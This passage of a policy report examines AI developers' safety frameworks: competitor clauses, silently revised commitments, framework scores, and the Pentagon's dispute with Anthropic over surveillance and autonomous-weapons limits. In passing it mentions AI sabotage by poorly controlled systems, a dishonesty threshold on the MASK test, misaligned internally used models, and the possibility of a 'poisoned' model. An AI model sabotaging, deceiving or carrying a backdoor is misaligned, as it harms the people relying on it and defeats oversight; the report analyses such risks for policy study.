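Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to some baseline, rather than absolute risk, which is the total. The baseline might be what people can do unaided, the models of an earlier year, or the company's own previous model. Williams and colleagues consider such comparisons generally sensible, partly because catastrophes are so rare that absolute risk is hard to estimate. But they worry about using the risk that competitors' models already pose as the baseline.

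Other industries seldom justify a risk by comparing it with the risks their competitors pose. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires them to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. A competitor clause can let a company compare itself with the least careful developer in the market instead.

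Total risk can rise a lot even if each company adds only a little. Suppose existing AI systems create a 2% chance per year of a major attack, and three firms have the same rule that a release may add at most half a percentage point to the existing risk. Firm A releases a model that raises the chance to 2.5%. Firm B takes that as its baseline and releases a model that raises the chance to 3%, and Firm C then does the same, raising it to 3.5%. Each firm has followed the rule and can truthfully say that most of the risk existed before its release. But together they have raised the risk by three quarters, and another such round of releases would bring it to 5%.

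A fixed baseline would prevent this. If all three firms had to measure from the original 2%, Firm A would have used up the whole allowance, and the others would have to strengthen their safeguards until their models added nothing more. Underestimates make the moving baseline worse. If each model adds twice its firm's estimate, the chance reaches 5% after only three releases.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

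Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 referred in some way to the risk from competitors' models. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The first frameworks of OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024) had no such provision. Both added one in 2025, after Anthropic had widened its own. They may have been following Anthropic's example or responding to the same pressure.

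OpenAI's clause is in section 4.3 of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's is in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. The table compares these clauses with the rules Anthropic adopted in 2026 for decisions that rely on marginal risk.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from others | Another developer's model has high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | A model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
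| What the company may do | Go ahead | Lower its safeguards, but keep them more protective than the other developer's | Adjust the level of security |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, plus the board and the trust if the comparison plays a major role | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | The company |
| What it must disclose | A comparison with competitors, its role in the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and Anthropic's efforts to get regulation | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | Nothing specific that Williams and colleagues report |

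Anthropic has the strictest procedure, because people outside its management must approve the decision. Only OpenAI's clause sets a minimum level of protection, requiring its safeguards to remain better than those of the developer it cites. OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Google DeepMind's clause is the narrowest, as it covers only security. Its previous version, from February 2025, went much further and made the adoption of its safety protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind deleted that sentence seven months later.

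OpenAI's minimum prevents an endless race to the bottom but may not keep standards high. Suppose its safeguards score 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's score 30. OpenAI could lower its own to 31, and so could every other firm with the same clause. None of them could go below 30, but one careless developer would be enough to let all of them weaken their safeguards. OpenAI would be held back only by its own judgement that doing so would meaningfully increase overall risk.

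### GovAI's analysis and the best defence

According to Williams and colleagues, a company making that judgement must establish that a rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It can easily go wrong at each step. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some of their safeguards confidential. As the release of Claude Opus 4 showed, a developer can be unsure whether even its own model has crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about a competitor's. A company under pressure may also err in its own favour, since it benefits from concluding that its rival is capable and careless.

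Williams and colleagues also describe cases where relaxing safeguards raises total risk even if the company has judged its rival correctly. Two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. Some harms grow with the number of users. If a careless chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a firm with 10 million users harms 100 people, and a firm with 100 million users that adopts the same standard harms another 1,000.

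Their example of such a harm is a chatbot's effect on mental health, which fits these frameworks poorly because they mainly cover catastrophes. Sabotage by an AI system might be a better example. Each additional company that runs a poorly controlled system creates another opportunity for disaster, so a company can't excuse running one by pointing to a rival that already does.

The best defence of competitor clauses concerns deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If that model is freely available, strict safeguards on every other model may inconvenience honest users and do little to stop the attacker, and a company could prevent more harm by spending its limited safety budget elsewhere. A clause that requires disclosure is also better than a strict promise the company would abandon under pressure, because outsiders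 learn in advance when the company may loosen its commitment and can demand its reasons when it does.

This defence is strongest when anyone can download the rival's model. Outsiders can then test its abilities and safeguards themselves, which removes much of the guesswork. Google DeepMind's clause is the easiest to justify on these grounds, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than a free one. The defence is much weaker when the rival's model is closed and only the company has compared the two models.

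## How safety frameworks are revised and how much companies disclose

When Anthropic loosened its promise to pause in February 2026, it announced the change and gave its reasons. It also changed dozens of other commitments in the same revision, most of which readers could not have identified from the announcement alone. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how common this is. The study covers 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each company published about its revisions. These disclosures include changelogs (lists of changes, usually at the back of the document), announcements, and redlines (copies that mark every deletion and insertion).

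### How the study counts a silent change

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement that the company will, aims to or may do something. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. A change that strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another counts as a weakening.

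The next step was to ask whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account identifies the commitment or its general area but leaves out the direction or substance, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent. With *M* material changes, of which *P* are partly announced and *S* are silent, there are two silent revision rates:

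- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, it described the changes as "two minor updates" and some edits for style and clarity. Of the 61 commitments Zhu found, Anthropic had kept 56, weakened four and added one. Anthropic published a redline that marks all five changes, so both rates are zero.

Without the redline, a reader would have only the entry on Anthropic's website and the changelog. Anthropic announced three of the five changes there. It partly announced a fourth, because the changelog mentions how Anthropic uses staff feedback on its risk reports but not which way the rule changed. Neither source mentions the fifth, which affects when a risk report must cover a model used inside the company. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced one, is therefore 2/5, or 40%. The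 lenient rate, which excludes it, is 1/5, or 20%.

### What the companies left out

Companies had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 64% were silent on the strict count (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient count, so about a third were partly announced.

Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 75% of these cases, they weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. They also added 173 commitments. If additions count as strengthening, 230 changes loosened the frameworks and 249 tightened them. However, a new commitment may not make up for a lost one, and a third of the additions come from a single revision by Meta.

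| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Share of changed commitments weakened, removed or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
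| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Google DeepMind has both the lowest strict rate and the second highest, for revisions seven months apart. The lowest, from April 2026, is mainly due to the company strengthening more commitments than it weakened. It clearly announced eight of the ten commitments it strengthened but none of the six it weakened.

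A long account of a revision can still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but left out 58 of the 86 changes on the strict count. OpenAI's list of twelve items, at under 2,000 words, was somewhat more complete. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, although eight revisions are too few to establish that.

On the strict count, companies silently made 70% of the changes that weakened their safety frameworks and 52% of those that strengthened them. On the lenient count, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%, a result Zhu reports only in an appendix. Companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely, but they were more often vague about the weakenings.

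### An announced weakening and a silent one

Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a model that its tests rated as high risk. Under the April 2026 version, Meta may release such a model if its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta disclosed this change clearly in the changelog, which lists the measure as changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

OpenAI made a less visible change in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the release of any model that reaches a "High" threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. According to Zhu, footnote 6 adds that models derived from one below the threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The footnote covers models that OpenAI has distilled (trained to imitate a larger model), quantised (stored with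 less precise numbers, to run more cheaply) or fine-tuned. OpenAI listed twelve changes at the back of the document, including its new competitor clause, but left this one out.

The footnote is reasonable for distilled and quantised models, which are usually weaker than the original. Fine-tuning is different because it can add a skill. If a model falls just short of the biological threshold and OpenAI then fine-tunes it on laboratory protocols, the new version might reach the threshold, and the footnote gives OpenAI a reason not to examine it closely. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, but OpenAI decides when to make them.

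OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. By Zhu's count, OpenAI had weakened, removed or moved 30 of the 32 commitments that it materially changed. The day after the update was published, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk one if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

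A framework can also improve in ways that a count of its commitments doesn't show. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the new version was clearer than the old one and much better on the danger from misaligned models used inside the company. It still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

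### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026 and published no account of any revision. A silent revision rate compares changes with an account, so xAI has no rate, and its absence flatters the industry's figures. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the overall rates would rise from 64% to 71% on the strict count and from 30% to 43% on the lenient one.

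*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In February xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it may do so. In June 2026 xAI dropped its requirement that a model be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty, and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk.

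xAI's February draft contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version in August omitted those thresholds. xAI gave no explanation, though it could fairly reply that a draft is not a promise or that it had set the thresholds badly.

Some companies have also replaced a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such files, most of which differed only in details such as typing errors or links. Meta made a more serious change when it replaced version 1.1 in March 2025. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the best existing ones, while the replacement covered only models that exceeded them, so two people with different copies of version 1.1 could disagree about whether it applied to the same model.

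### Concealment or divided work?

Silent changes need not be deliberate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, argued that in a large organisation with specialised departments nobody sees everything that has gone wrong. Similarly, the people who write a changelog may list the changes they intended and never learn what the security team or the lawyers altered. This would explain why accounts are patchy, but not why weakened rules are less visible than strengthened ones. Zhu thinks decoupling explains that difference better, since a company that displays its rules to outsiders has reason to talk about what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens, but Zhu does not claim to know anyone's motives.

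Under the lenient count, companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, which complicates this argument. The vagueness still needs explaining, and some of the wording is hard to attribute to divided work. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to every twelve and described the change as "adjusting the update cadence". Whoever wrote that surely knew whether the discussions would become more or less frequent. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the multiple and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

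The most likely cause is that companies write these accounts partly as publicity, and that the writers have ordinary gaps in their knowledge. A plan to hide bad news is a poor explanation, because Meta and Anthropic openly announced some of their most controversial changes, and every company published the full text of its new framework.

### How reliable the figures are

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, working with a set of language models. A Claude model did the first pass, other runs and versions of Claude checked it, and Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The public coding sheet includes the passages behind each judgement, so others can check it, but coding by independent humans would be more convincing.

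The lenient rate is the least reliable figure. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, mostly because he recoded many "silent" changes as "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, and each matched the final codes about three quarters of the time when choosing between announced, partly announced and silent.

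The number of silent changes also depends on how the researcher divides the text. If a company mentions a section in general terms and the researcher splits that section into three commitments instead of one, the number can triple. The rates fall to 49% and 20% when changes are counted by section. Counting by sentence can also make a change look larger than it was. In 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced one promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly" to reduce the risk, which the study counts as a silent weakening. But the same version kept a general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

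The evidence that companies are quieter about weakenings is suggestive. The statistical test behind it treats every change as independent, although one team may have written all the changes in a document and the account of them. The pattern's appearance in seven of the eight revisions is more persuasive. This would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. However, OpenAI's revision contributes only two strengthenings. The finding that accounts are incomplete is much better supported, but judging whether 64% is unusually high would require figures from other industries.

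### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, assessed how much the frameworks commit companies to. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, so the company's third place deserves some caution.

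The benchmark is deliberately demanding and the industry is young, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve their frameworks without devising new provisions.

Companies lost many points for discretionary language. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine of the twelve frameworks as having conditions for halting deployment. xAI's is one of the nine, but xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's leaders are "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The companies mostly used words such as "severe" without defining them.

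The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and the best provisions combined would score 75%.

- Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for these risks, and eight companies scored zero.
- Seven companies did not provide for internal audits. G42 and Anthropic made the firmest commitments to outside ones, but Anthropic's reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.
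- OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without its Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse them.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Most of these arrangements are familiar from banking and other industries, so technical uncertainty is a poor excuse for lacking them. Google DeepMind even became less specific in September 2025, when it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". This makes it harder for outsiders to ask the right people whether they approved a release.

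### What a framework can show about conduct

Companies earn these scores, like those in the earlier indexes, for what they write, and the results depend on what the researchers count. For example, Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute, which also considers research and model cards, put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card.

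Outsiders can prove that a company broke its framework if the rule is definite and the events are dated, but they cannot tell from the framework alone whether the company ran its tests properly or had a stricter rule in private. They know that Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024 only because Anthropic reported it.

Even vague wording shows how much a company could do without breaking its word. Under its framework, xAI "may" notify the authorities of an imminent threat, so it could tell nobody without breaching the framework. Readers also need to check which version of a framework a score describes. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026.

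### Redlines and lists of changes

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stricter or looser. Anthropic's entry for version 3.4 comes close to this for one change, a looser rule on sharing risk reports with staff, by giving both the old requirement and the new one.

A redline shows changes that a company forgot to list or thought unimportant. But it marks a new comma as prominently as a deleted promise, so the reader has to work out which edits matter. Six of the fifteen marked passages in version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework were only editorial. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost every line, so a list would probably help readers more. Publishing both works best, because the list depends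 on the company's own view of what is material and the redline lets outsiders check it.

Changes are hard to track if the old text disappears or a commitment moves to another document. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for legal purposes, with a changelog covering four versions. The three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosted them, so Zhu could not verify the changelog. When Anthropic revised its main policy in February 2026, its commitments on security audits remained only in the compliance framework, in weaker form, and Anthropic did not tell readers where to find them when it explained the revision. OpenAI (2026) now also has a separate framework for legal requirements, so anyone following its commitments must compare two documents over time.

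California's law requires large developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but a company can explain why it rewrote its framework without listing the commitments it dropped.

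## Military use: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's contract terms

Safety frameworks deal mainly with whether a company may release a model. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with it afterwards, and a large customer can negotiate a contract with different terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the last two restrictions from its terms for military work. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from federal business. Anthropic sued, and the court documents quote emails and memos that would normally have stayed confidential.

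### Published limits from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024. The company then deleted the words "military and warfare" but still barred customers from using its models to develop weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 it replaced the pledge with language about human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change partly by citing a global competition for AI leadership between countries, rather than companies, in which they thought democracies should lead.

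Anthropic had separate rules for ordinary customers and the military, and anyone who read only the commercial policy would have thought the company stricter with the military than it was. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare means using weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

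OpenAI has since returned to naming specific prohibited uses. Its July 2026 principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The demand, the refusal and the blacklist

Until the winter of 2026, the Pentagon had recorded no security concern about Anthropic. It had granted the company top-secret clearance after an 18-month check, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That September, according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up all but two of its restrictions.

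Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 9 January 2026, while the two sides were still negotiating, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

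Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

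Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

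After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed it the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published excerpts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", essentially the term Anthropic had rejected, but adds conditions. The table compares those conditions with Anthropic's terms as the California court described them.

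| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own filters, and its cleared staff |

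OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third on automated decisions, and that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's. It has a good argument on enforcement because it runs its models on a cloud service and can control and update the filters, whereas Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a forbidden use.

However, the clause on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's red line. The red line rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of some weapon, the clause would no longer cover it. OpenAI replies that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require running them on the device. Keeping the models off the device makes such a use harder but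 may not prevent it, since a drone with a data link could receive its targets from a model in the cloud.

The surveillance clause had a similar gap at first. It forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law, but did not mention data the government buys. On 2 March, three days after making the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate tracking that expressly covers purchased data. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. The added text does restrict the Pentagon, and it addresses purchased data more explicitly than any wording the court quotes from Anthropic's policy. But it covers only intentional surveillance, and Amodei's concern was partly about information collected unintentionally.

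Amodei dismissed the OpenAI arrangement as "safety theater" in a staff memo obtained by The Information. His criticism calls for caution because OpenAI had just taken his customer, and so does OpenAI's praise for its own terms. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* asks the better question of why the Pentagon would accept terms it had just rejected from Anthropic. The most likely answer in the text is that OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to the government's own rules.

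### Who decides what is lawful

Suppose an agency wants to buy the location records of a million phones from a data broker and use a model to work out who attended a protest. No statute clearly forbids the purchase. If the contract bans mass surveillance, the agency and the supplier have to decide whether this qualifies, and the supplier's opinion counts. Under a contract that allows all lawful purposes, the only question is whether any law forbids it. The agency's own lawyers answer that first, and if the work is classified, the supplier may never hear of it.

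The rules can also change. Congress can amend a statute, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives without asking Congress. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined this claim within days. The published wording supports the claim only in part. It gives a date for one document, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for a requirement to test such systems. The phrases "applicable law" and "Department policy" have no date, and a government lawyer could reasonably read them as whatever is in force at the time.

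A contract can override a published usage policy because the policy binds a customer only if the customer has agreed to it. A company might publicly prohibit using its model to design weapons, then sign a contract with a defence ministry that permits all lawful uses and prevails over the policy wherever the two conflict. An engineer at the ministry could then ask the model for help with a missile without breaking any rule. The company could leave the policy on its website unchanged, and the public would not know that different terms applied to the ministry.

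Military suppliers often work through intermediaries, which hides the terms further. The Pentagon used Claude through partner companies' platforms, so anyone trying to establish everything it was permitted to do would have to see both Anthropic's agreement with the partner and the partner's agreement with the department. Even people close to the dispute describe the terms differently. In November 2026 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither is one of the two restrictions that the California court found Anthropic had refused to drop.

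### Two rulings on two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It won in one and lost in the other, which is why reports by late 2026 differed on whether it had beaten the Pentagon.

| | San Francisco (district court) | Washington (appeals court) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
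| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Cause of the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic then gave uncontradicted evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government later said its true concern was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin also thought that Michael's friendly email of 4 March was inconsistent with his memo calling Anthropic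 a hostile party.

The judges in Washington read the 2018 act more broadly. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to Claude afterwards. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but they held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives.

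Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She wrote that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost under an ABC News headline. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* instead summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition. This is probably a mistake, since that view would have given her little reason to dissent.

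The appeals judges said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings do not contradict each other on the statutes. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial cause of the punishment, while the majority in Washington found that they played no part.

In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. A contractor has to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing, and it may use Claude for its other customers. Agencies cannot enforce Trump's government-wide ban. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the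 case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

### Should the government or the supplier set the limits?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If each supplier set its own limits, what the military could lawfully do would depend on whose model it had installed. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over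 lawful uses.

Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an attack could not sensibly wait for a supplier to respond.

Anthropic's best argument differs for the two restrictions. On weapons, it was claiming to know how its product fails, as a manufacturer does when it refuses to certify an engine for a certain load. The Pentagon can test models itself and may disagree, but it has no obvious right to Anthropic's consent. On surveillance, Anthropic has no special expertise. But the argument that an elected government should decide is also weaker there, because the people under surveillance would be the voters who are supposed to hold that government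 to account, and they could not object to a classified programme they had never heard of.

Even if both sides accepted that Congress should decide, they would still disagree about what happens until it does. A contract for all lawful uses permits whatever Congress has not yet considered, while a named restriction forbids it. Anthropic's position is easier to defend because the company did not claim a right to keep the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin accepted that the department was free to choose one. So even if a government is right that suppliers should not set military policy, it can still be wrong to punish one that declines the work. The weakness in Anthropic's offer is that changing suppliers takes time. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

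### Competition, and a government that wanted fewer limits

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is unusually direct evidence of competition. The Pentagon told Anthropic directly that it could buy elsewhere, and did so within hours of the deadline. In the case of GPT-4o, outsiders had to infer a rival's influence from the timing of a conference. When a rival is ready to supply, a company that refuses may lose its contract without preventing the use it objected to. Whether that happened here depends on how well OpenAI's filters and clauses work, which outsiders cannot check.

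Although it competes with Anthropic, OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Some customers rewarded Anthropic's refusal. Built In reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% in the days after OpenAI's announcement and that Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause during the same few days. It said the change was for clarity, but the timing suggests that criticism helped. This is some of the better evidence for a race to the top, but the change depended on a public dispute, and most contract terms never become the subject of one.

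The cost to Anthropic is harder to establish. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In April the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation. Their order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), quoted Amodei as saying that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. The two statements are compatible because Amodei was describing the narrow formal designation, while the revenue estimate assumed that the whole ban would stand, which Lin's injunction has so far prevented.

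In the same week that it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, citing its competitors. It could have given the same reason for accepting the terms. By refusing, it risked losing one group of customers, at least until the government escalated, whereas a pause could make it fall behind the frontier. Still, Anthropic kept to a stated limit despite a deadline, a waiting competitor and a large penalty.

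The Pentagon penalized caution, whereas people who worry about competition between developers usually hope that governments will penalize carelessness. Hegseth's January order applied the same pressure to every AI supplier, and the pressure will increase if the Washington ruling stands. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but the Pentagon could use the same statute against OpenAI if the two came to disagree about what is lawful. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, and it kept more technical control over its military deployment than Anthropic ever had.

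## Models used inside companies before the public sees them

Usage policies and contracts govern customers, but the developer's own staff usually use a new model first and may have it to themselves for weeks or months. Some of that delay is unavoidable because the company needs time to test the model, build filters and set aside enough computers to run it for millions of people. Meanwhile, the model can do useful work, and staff may notice faults that the tests missed.

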